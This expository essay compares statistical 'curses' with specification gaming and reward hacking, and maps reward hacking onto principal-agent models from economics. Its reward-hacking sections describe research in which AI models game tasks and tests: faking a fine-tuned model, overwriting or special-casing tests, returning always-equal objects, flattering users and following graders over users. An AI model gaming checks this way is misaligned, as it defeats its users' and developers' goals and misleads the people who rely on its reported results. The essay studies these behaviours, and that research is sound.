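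"Winner's curse" has become a jingle, one name for different things. Thaler applies it to a puzzle with only one bidder, who wants to buy a company worth anywhere from $0 to $100 a share to its present owners. All values in that range are equally likely, and the company is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owners know the true value, and they accept any offer that at least matches it. If they accept $60 a share, a share is worth $30 to them on average and $45 to the buyer, an average loss of $15 for the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, yet more than 90% of the people in the experiment made one. Having an offer accepted is evidence that the company is worth less, just as winning an auction is, but here nobody has selected the highest of several noisy estimates.

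Statisticians use "winner's curse" when someone picks the treatment that did best in an experiment, where there is no bidding. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found two definitions in use. One compares the chosen treatment's estimate with its own true value, and the other compares it with the true value of the best treatment. Suppose that treatment A is truly worth 10 and treatment B is worth 8, but the experiment puts A at 9 and B at 11, so a manager chooses B. The estimate is 3 too high by the first definition and 1 too high by the second. The manager loses the difference of 2 by choosing B instead of A. In their simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. The uncorrected averages worked well for choosing a treatment, even where they poorly estimated how well it would work.

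### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they make independent errors in judging it. If each acts whenever the action seems worthwhile, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

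Suppose that the action's true value is −1 and that each member's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One member will wrongly judge the value to be positive with a probability of about 0.16, and rightly judge it to be negative with a probability of about 0.84. With five members, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.8413⁵ ≈ 0.58.

Bostrom and colleagues write that the unilateralist's curse and the winner's curse have "the same basic structure" but differ in the agents' goals and the nature of the decision. In both, the highest of several estimates of the same thing determines the outcome. But an auction always has a winner, while an action might never be taken, and extra actors do harm only if the action is bad. If the action's true value were +1, a single actor would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, while five actors would all hold back about once in 10,000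 cases.

Whether this is a curse in practice therefore depends on how many of the actions people consider are harmful, which the mathematics can't determine. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their case for restraint.

### Which remedies carry over

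The commenter was largely right about the mathematics. Each of the six effects can arise when two quantities are imperfectly correlated and someone looks at the cases that are extreme on one of them. If the terms were interchangeable, a remedy for one effect would also work for the others, but only some do.

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which is the value one would have expected before seeing the estimate. This works equally well for the employer's test scores. Shrinking can also change which option looks best. For example, two options might come from a population with an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first is estimated at 3 with a standard error of 2, and the second at 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. After shrinking, the estimates become 0.6 and 1.2, so the second option now looks better.

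Bidders should shrink their estimates too, but as the table showed, they must then account for the number of rivals. Shrinking towards a prior of zero does not prevent the unilateralist's curse, because a positive estimate stays positive and the actor still acts. A negative prior would stop some of these actions, but it would not account for the number of other people who could act.

A fresh measurement is another remedy with limits. A second test with independent luck gives the employer an unbiased estimate of the chosen applicant's ability. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that new data may not help if a statistical model has a lasting bias. They simulated a program for matching refugees to cities and arranged the data so that no matching could beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method still estimated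 employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data does not reliably fix this, because two models trained on separate halves can have the same bias.

One part of the advice for bidders does apply to the unilateralist's curse. An actor can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if values and errors are both standard normal, each of two actors should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. With four actors, this cuts the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, but raises the chance that they all pass up an action worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%. Advice about how much to bid has no equivalent, since the actors aren't buying anything.

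People do not easily transfer the advice even from one auction to another. Thaler describes an experiment in which construction managers who regularly bid for contracts did no better than students in a similarly structured laboratory auction. The experimenters concluded that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own business rather than the theory behind them.

Rules for group decisions transfer least well from one curse to another. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that a group could lift the curse by letting only its tallest member decide. In the example with five members, this would reduce the chance of a harmful action from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. The tallest-member rule doesn't help with the optimizer's curse, because a person can suffer that curse alone. Among bidders,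 an agreement that only one will make an offer is collusion. Thaler writes that baseball team owners seem to have adopted this tactic after concluding that they were overpaying for players.

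## Specification gaming and reward hacking

"Specification gaming" and "reward hacking" both come from AI research, unlike the names for the winner's curse and its relatives, which come from several fields. Specification gaming is satisfying the literal statement of an objective while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is getting a high score from a reward or evaluation in a way its designer did not want. Both definitions fit a well-known case in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system on a boat-racing game. Power-ups earned points, and the boat learned to spin in circles collecting them instead of racing.

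"Specification gaming" and "reward hacking" are nearly a jangle, two names for one phenomenon. But "reward hacking" is also a jingle, because researchers use it for two phenomena that can have different causes and need different remedies.

### Where the names come from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, includes reward hacking among its topics. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes it as AI systems exploiting flaws in their reward functions to score highly without doing what their designers intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments, calls the problem "reward gaming". Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who co-wrote that paper, published a list of examples in 2018 under the name "specification gaming",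 and she and her colleagues used that term again in a 2020 DeepMind article.

Krakovna's list covered evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning. These algorithms produce many candidate designs, keep those that score best on a "fitness function", and vary them to make the next generation. In 1998 an evolved program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by creating forces so large that the physics simulator overflowed and treated them as zero. In 2002 an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Neither case involved reinforcement learning, so if "reward" means the score in reinforcement learning, reward hacking is one kind of specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It mentions the boat, the circuit and universities that reject their best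 applicants to look more selective, and says that such failures are called "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning.

Many other authors treat the terms as synonyms. The forum essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses them interchangeably and quotes a definition that begins "Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming". The paper by Skalse and colleagues exists under two titles. One copy is called *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, and a diagram in the other version labels a reward "gameable" where the text uses "hackable". The choice of term makes little difference to people who study only reinforcement learning, because both terms cover the same cases there.

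Some researchers also distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary between gaming and tampering imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize every form of tampering.

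### The first formal definition

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues published what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a proxy reward with a true reward that expresses what people want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. Let *P*(π) be the total proxy reward that policy π earns on average, and *T*(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

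*P*(π′) > *P*(π) and *T*(π′) < *T*(π).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true one.

The example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy leaves out some rooms. The last row of the table adds a robot that makes some choices at random.

| Policy | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom | True reward |
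|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 while lowering the true reward from 2 to 1. The proxy that counts two rooms also omits something the owner wants, but as long as the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, no switch can raise this proxy and lower the true reward.

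The two-room proxy is also hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time can switch to cleaning only the attic. This raises its proxy score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers its true reward from 1.5 to 1.

The paper's main theorem shows that a proxy is unhackable on certain sets of policies only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem applies to any set that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every small variation of it. The set of all policies, including randomized ones, meets this condition. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that do not depend on earlier history.

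The proof works because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some step raises one and lowers the other. An open set of policies always has room for that step. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because they too include an open set.

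If the set of policies is finite, it may not contain the policy that step would reach. A second theorem shows that any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has a nontrivial unhackable proxy that doesn't rank policies exactly as the true reward does. The two-room proxy is an example, as long as the robot can't choose its actions at random.

The main theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a reward counts as hackable if any policy could exploit it, and training may never find that policy. The definition is also symmetric, so a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, although no one would worry about that. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

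### Hacking compared with what?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition of reward hacking that fits the proxies people actually choose. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true reward would give terrible results, but nobody would call the opposite reward a proxy. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad a result must be, since a mediocre result is not always a hack.

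One definition of reward hacking starts with a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was higher when total commute times were lower, and the proxy was average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But the cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38. A system trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93.

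Under this definition, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. In the cleaning robot example, suppose the base policy cleans each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximizes the attic-only proxy may clean only the attic and earn a true reward of 1, which is reward hacking. If the base policy instead cleans each room a quarter of the time, it earns 0.75, so the same attic-cleaning robot is an improvement. Under the 2022 definition, the proxy is hackable in both cases.

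The definition also suggests countering reward hacking by penalizing a policy for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the true reward that depends on how far the policy strays and how strong the correlation is. With the best penalty they tried in the traffic simulator, the true reward was −1.15, about twice as good as the base policy's.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 2022 definition to the policies that score highest on the proxy. The proxy combines several rewards, and hacking occurs if, for every policy that maximizes the combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined reward but a higher true reward. Hacking can therefore occur even when no single reward is flawed, because the flaw can lie in how developers combine them.

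### One name for two phenomena

All these definitions compare a reward function with what its designer wanted, and none mentions a prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. But people also say "reward hacking" when a language model cheats on a task in its prompt, even if they know nothing about its training reward.

In one example, METR, an organization that tests AI models, asked models to speed up a program without changing what it did. The program fine-tuned a language model, which means it trained an existing model further. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview rewrote the program to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, so that the result would look fine-tuned.

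*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two phenomena, which the paper calls "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". Plainer names for them are reward exploitation and task cheating.

| | Reward exploitation | Task cheating |
|---|---|---|
| What the model scores well on | The reward function in its training | A test or measure that the model knows about |
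| Whose intention it defeats | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training optimize the model for that score? | Yes, by definition | Not necessarily |
| What an observer has to know | The behaviour and the training reward | The behaviour and the task |

One of the essay's examples of task cheating is a request for a haiku about nature, to be judged on its syllables and its number of nature words. The model writes "tree" five times as the first line. This meets the stated criteria, and anyone can see the trick without knowing how the model was trained. By contrast, the boat's spinning in circles is reward exploitation only if training rewarded it.

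The shared name can lead readers to infer a cause that nobody has tested. The essay describes a paper that explained specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrated it with language models that cheated at chess. A reader could easily conclude that the models cheated because their training had rewarded cheating. That may be true, but the chess games do not establish it, and the paper did not examine any training process.

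### Cheating without a flawed reward

If reward exploitation and task cheating are different phenomena, each should sometimes occur without the other. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports an attempt to produce cheating by training a model only on honest answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received programming problems with tests for checking the solutions. One test for each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case.

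The experimenters told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then selected honest solutions, removed any remaining cheats, and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples after deleting the encouragement to cheat from the prompts.

The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. The honest solutions alone could not explain the increase, because training on the same solutions reduced cheating when the experimenters left the encouragement in the prompts.

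The likely explanation is that training on the reasoning the model wrote before each solution made it think about passing tests, even when nobody encouraged it to. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. The experimenters also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before this training. In every model, though, deleting the encouragement from the examples led to more cheating than leaving it in.

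The experiment used no reward function, since the model learned by imitating examples. A developer who cared about reasoning might still call the training signal flawed, because the labels were perfect only for the final answers and the training also reinforced suspicious reasoning. But *Confusion around the term reward hacking* warns against treating every kind of training as if it had a hidden reward function, because any bad behaviour that a model learned would then count as reward exploitation. The experiment shows that task cheating can have another cause. It doesn't show that this cause is common, and the experimenters think it almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat.

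Hu and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write documents about a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks rewards. The documents discussed this behaviour but contained no examples of it. Another set described a Claude that never hacks rewards. The researchers trained several models on each set, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

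| Model | Before training | After documents about a Claude that hacks | After documents about a Claude that never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a test series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A Haiku model (Anthropic's small model line) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The figures are the share of responses that another model classified as reward hacking. Some of the criteria were vague, such as whether a description used pretentious language, so an honest response could also be classified as reward hacking. One mid-sized model showed no increase.

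A programming test gave clearer evidence. The Haiku models first went through some reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. They were then shown the grading code, which had a flaw that let them replace the test with one that always passed. The model trained on documents about a Claude that reward hacks tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. The reinforcement learning had not rewarded cheating, but the effect was small, and further training in more realistic settings reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero.

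Models can also learn to cheat by imitating examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning two openly available models on examples of exploits and testing them on 13 new types. The models showed similar ability to cheat when the prompt told them to look for exploits, with both finding about 35% of them. Their tendency to cheat without that instruction was very different, with GPT-OSS 20B exploiting about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%.

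### Exploiting a reward without cheating

The traffic experiment is a simple case of reward exploitation without task cheating, because nobody had given the self-driving cars a task in words. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated insulin controller. Its true reward reflected the patient's health, while the proxy mainly rewarded saving money on insulin. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599.0 (in thousands).

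Language models provide a better test than systems without prompts, which can't cheat on a prompt. They can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted, if the people or models that judge their answers prefer it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* includes sycophancy among the behaviours that flawed training signals can teach. A model that praises a weak poem may be exploiting a training reward, but it isn't gaming any test the user has set.

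Task cheating can be recognized without knowing how the model was trained, because the model meets the letter of a stated standard but not its spirit. Someone could argue that flattery is also task cheating, since every conversation includes an unstated task to be honest and helpful. But this would extend the term to cases where there is no stated standard to check the model's behavior against.

Li and colleagues trained language models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, a small model trained only for correctness worked through the problem and gave the right answer, 4. A version trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote only the wrong answer, 1. This version had learned a behaviour that training mistakenly rewarded. It was not cheating on the stated task, because the question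 did not ask for brevity or describe any scoring rule.

When training simply added the rewards for correctness and brevity, a larger model, Qwen3-4B, had a 22% chance of getting at least one correct answer in four attempts. The chance was 58% when a short answer earned extra credit only if it was also correct.

### When they coincide

Reward exploitation and task cheating often occur together, which helps explain why both are called reward hacking. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a 2025 Anthropic paper in which models learned to cheat on programming tests. A program usually passes a test if its output equals the correct answer. The models made their programs return an object whose equality rules were altered so that it counted as equal to anything. This was reward exploitation because training rewarded the models for passing tests. It was also task cheating because it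 defeated the tests for the programming task in the prompt.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* covers more cases of overlap, such as models that learn to special-case incorrect tests or to overwrite the function that evaluates them. To counter this without correcting the flawed training signal, developers collect responses to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model on those responses paired with prompts that permit it. This reduced both the programming cheats and learned sycophancy.

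In the experiment with honest solutions, the prompts changed in the opposite direction, from encouraging cheating when the responses were generated to neutral in training. Both results suggest that what a model learns from a response depends on the prompt paired with it in training, as well as on whether the response deserved a reward.

### What repairing the reward can fix

A developer who finds models overwriting tests can fix the training environment, for example by protecting the test files. This removes the cause if the models learned to overwrite tests because they were rewarded for it, but it doesn't address cheating that a model learned from documents or from imitating other models' reasoning. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* also mentions the speculative possibility that well-designed rewards teach a model to be persistent, and that the model then cheats when it can't succeed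 honestly. Such a model might need training to admit when it can't complete a task.

Penalizing a policy for diverging from a base policy has a similar limit. The penalty can prevent training from introducing a new exploit, but if the base policy already cheats, staying close to it preserves the cheating.

Instructions can reduce task cheating without further training, but not reliably. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives results for programming problems with no honest solution. These tests were separate from the training environments, so they measured task cheating. An instruction not to hack reduced Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 37.5% to 20.0%. With the instruction, the rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 45.0% to 37.5% on the same problems but rose from 24.0% to 31.6% on impossible tasks that involved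 operating a computer.

Anthropic was working on both causes in September 2026. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the company wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour and was expanding its alignment training. It added that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance.

According to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), by December 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a low cheating rate doesn't show that the training rewards are sound, because a flawed reward can also teach flattery or deception, which a test for cheating may not detect.

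Task cheating and reward exploitation also pose different dangers. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes task cheating as more of a nuisance than an immediate threat. The important exception is that a model that subtly cuts corners might do worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, because success in alignment is harder to measure. The harm from reward exploitation ranges from trivial to grave. A model might learn to overuse the word "genuinely", or to deceive people, because a reward favoured it. When training rewards task cheating, the model may also generalize to broader misbehaviour and then hide it from its developers.

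### Models that pursue reward itself

One objection is that the distinction between reward exploitation and task cheating would disappear in a model that wants reward, because such a model would treat "get a high training reward" as its task. If it worked out that its grader liked flattery, it might flatter people to cheat on that task, and reward exploitation would then look much like task cheating. The essay accepts this but says that, as far as its author knows, nobody has yet observed such a model. This fits TurnTrout's view that trained systems probably won't pursue reward.

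Newer evidence strengthens the reply. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as adjusting behaviour to what the model believes its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

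A model may follow a grader's preference because it assumes that the user shares it. To rule this out, the researchers trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. One copy read that graders reward a particular coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does.

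For example, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that always followed the developer would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this test at several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. Late in the run, whether the model kept a promise in one test depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

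Reward-seeking and reward hacking also tended to go together. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack rewards had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training changed another model, Kimi K2.5, much less.

These results don't show that the two phenomena are the same in current models. The researchers measured a tendency that varies in strength, and their definition includes models that seek reward only as a means to something else, while the essay described a model that values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues also write that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may have a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests without thinking about reward, while a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

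In a complete reward seeker, instances of reward exploitation and task cheating would overlap, but the two concepts would still be distinct, and the overlap would be limited to models of that kind. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against misbehaviour may only teach it new beliefs about what earns reward. If a developer repaired the reward, the cheating might stop during training but return wherever the model believed that nobody was grading honesty.

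## Reward hacking and the principal-agent problem in economics

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal can't fully observe. Employers and employees are the usual example. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), economists see AI alignment as one kind of principal-agent problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that reward hacking has the same mathematical structure as a well-known economic model of workers who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure.

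### Paying for what can be measured

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of an employer who hires a gold miner and sees the gold but not the work. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if not. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so the mine yields $1,000 on average. With a $100 bonus for a good find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If that makes up for the effort, the average yield rises to $1,500, and the employer keeps about $1,433 of it after paying bonuses. Economists call the hidden effort moral hazard. They use the term adverse selection for hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows that it is faulty.

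The bonus works because gold is all the employer wants from the miner. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers based on students' scores on tests of basic skills, teachers may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some may also cheat. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing test answers to students to improve her performance rating.

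In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks. The effort produces a benefit *B* for the employer and has a personal cost *C* for the worker. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate *a* for each unit of measured performance, and the measure contains random error with variance *v*. If *k* is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk, the two parties together gain

*B* − *C* − ½ × *k* × *a*² × *v*.

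The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain. The employer chooses *a* knowing that the worker will then choose whatever effort suits the worker best.

Suppose a contractor remodelling a kitchen will happily work ten hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and care. Let the value of the job be the square root of (hours spent on speed × hours spent on care). On a fixed price, the contractor can follow the homeowner's wishes and spend five hours on each, which gives a value of 5. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra. Care is just as tiring, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed, and the value falls to 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in cases like this the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. They offered this as a reason why home remodelling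 contracts so seldom reward timely completion. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for effort.

### The same model for an AI system

Wang and Huang replace the employer with an AI designer, the worker with the AI system and the pay scheme with whatever evaluates the system in training. They call this "a precise instance of the multi-task moral hazard problem". Their main result rests on four assumptions, which they call axioms:

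- The quality of the system's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions.

Let *eᵢ* be the effort that goes into dimension *i*. More effort always improves quality, but each extra unit improves it by less. The designer values each unit of quality in dimension *i* at *wᵢ* and wants the largest possible total. The system behaves as if it were maximizing a total with different weights:

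measured dimension: effective weight = λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ*

unmeasured dimension: effective weight = (1 − λ)*wᵢ*

Here *rᵢ* is the weight that the evaluation gives to dimension *i*. The alignment gap, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives behaviour. The words "as if" matter because the formula describes behaviour and doesn't require the system to want anything.

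According to the main proposition, the system puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the designer would choose, which lowers the total value. A fixed amount of effort is best divided when moving a little of it from one dimension to another gains nothing. Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change that division. But the formula multiplies every unmeasured weight by 1 − λ and every measured weight by something larger, because measured dimensions also receive λ*rᵢ*. This makes the measured dimensions relatively more attractive, so the system moves effort towards them.

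For example, suppose that the designer values accuracy and clarity equally, with a weight of 1 each, and that the evaluation measures only clarity, with a reward weight of 1. Quality is the square root of effort, there is one unit of effort to divide, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The designer would like 0.5 for each dimension, which gives a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The effective weights, however, are

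clarity: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

accuracy: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

With square roots, the best division is proportional to the squares of the weights, here 4 to 1. Clarity gets 0.8 and accuracy 0.2, so the value falls to √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34. With an alignment gap of 0.9, accuracy would get only 0.01 and the value would be about 1.09.

### What the mapping keeps and what it drops

| Employer and worker | Designer and AI system |
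|---|---|
| The employer values several tasks but can't measure them all | The designer values several dimensions but can't measure them all |
| Tasks compete because total effort is costly | Dimensions compete because total effort is fixed |
| The worker does some work without a bonus | The system gives some weight to the designer's goals |
| The employer chooses how strongly to reward each task | The reward weights are given, and always positive |
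| The worker receives a wage, dislikes risk and can turn the job down | No counterpart |

The shift of effort towards measured tasks carries over to AI because tasks compete for the same effort in both models. The miner's problem does not arise in the AI model, which attaches no penalty to effort, so the system always uses all the effort it has. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) draws the same contrast between a person who cuts corners to save effort and an AI agent that does "its best" at a goal people have communicated badly.

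The choice of contract is a more serious omission, because the most striking economic result is about what the employer should do. If the designer in the example could set the reward for clarity to zero, both effective weights would be 0.5, effort would again be split evenly, and the value would return to 1.41. This is equivalent to paying the contractor a fixed price, which works well if the contractor already knows how to build a kitchen. But language models learn much of what they do from training on evaluations, and without any reward, a model might give no weight to accuracy or clarity. The equations can't represent this, because they treat the alignment gap as independent of the rewards.

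A milder version of the remedy is more practical. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) had already brought it from economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They suggested that if a designer can reward a self-driving car precisely for speed but only unreliably for cooperating with other drivers, it may be better to weaken the reward for speed. In the example above, cutting the reward weight for clarity from 1 to 0.25 changes the split to 0.61 and 0.39 and recovers almost 90% of the lost value.

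Another economic remedy is to make the agent an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives. Strong rewards for sales are less dangerous for franchisees because they lose their own money if they neglect the restaurant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that the equivalent for an AI agent is to give it the true human utility function, meaning everything people value. A restaurant chain can transfer ownership by contract, but an AI designer would first have to solve the original problem of specifying what people value.

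Wang and Huang's AI model also leaves out cheating. It assumes that the designer values every dimension, so effort is sometimes misplaced but never worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for activities that improve the measure without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating accounts. A language model that overwrites its tests resembles the teacher who handed out the answers, and Wang and Huang's model does not cover this behavior. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists under-investment in unmeasured quality as one of several mechanisms that people call reward hacking, and warns against combining them into a single rate. The mapping therefore covers only part of reward hacking, and the older economic model covers more of it than the AI model does.

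### How much the weights assume

The main proposition depends mostly on the formula for the effective weights. The formula lowers the weight on unmeasured dimensions and raises the weight on measured ones, and the neglect of unmeasured dimensions follows from this in a few lines. The proof can't establish whether training produces such weights, because that is a question about AI systems.

The formula also does not follow from the fact that evaluation is limited. Wang and Huang argue that a reward model that gives a single score, however complex its internals, controls only one dimension of quality. But a single score can be the sum of accuracy and clarity, and a system trained on that sum would divide its effort equally between them, with nothing lost. A designer needs a score with the right weights, not a separate score for every dimension. Real reward models often have the wrong weights,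 which is a good reason to expect distortion, but using a single score does not cause that error.

Two further results go beyond what the model supports. One concerns a dimension's "distortion index", which is its effective weight divided by its true weight. Wang and Huang state that a measured dimension with an index below 1 will get too little effort, but this depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. If the reward weight for clarity in the example is 0.5, its effective weight is 0.75 and its index is below 1, yet clarity still gets 0.69 of the effort when the designer wanted 0.5.

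The other result is about AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. An agent can use each tool, and each pair of tools, well or badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators are unlikely to keep up, so the share of dimensions they measure will fall towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe "without bound".

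The main proposition doesn't imply this, since it shows only that there is some distortion. Suppose there are many equally valuable dimensions, with the same reward weight and alignment gap as in the original example. The system loses 5.1% of the possible value if the evaluation measures half of them, 5.7% if it measures a third, and only 0.5% if it measures one in a hundred. The system still puts four times as much effort into each measured dimension as into each unmeasured one, but so few are measured that the others lose little. More tools may well make reward hacking worse, for example if the few measured dimensions carry very large rewards, but this needs a separate argument.

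An earlier principal-agent model of AI, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), does allow unlimited losses. In this model, a robot changes the world to maximize a proxy that includes only some of the things a person values. Resources are limited, so taking them away from anything the proxy omits leaves more for what it includes. If the process settles down, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. In one example, the operators of a website value advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and the well-being of its community, but can put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The total value rises at first and then falls.

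Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off if the things omitted from the objective can fall far enough. In the example with accuracy and clarity, by contrast, the value can't fall below 1, because unmeasured quality can't fall below zero. Both are principal-agent models of AI, but their worst cases differ because they make different assumptions about how far neglected things can fall.

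### Looking for the predicted distortions

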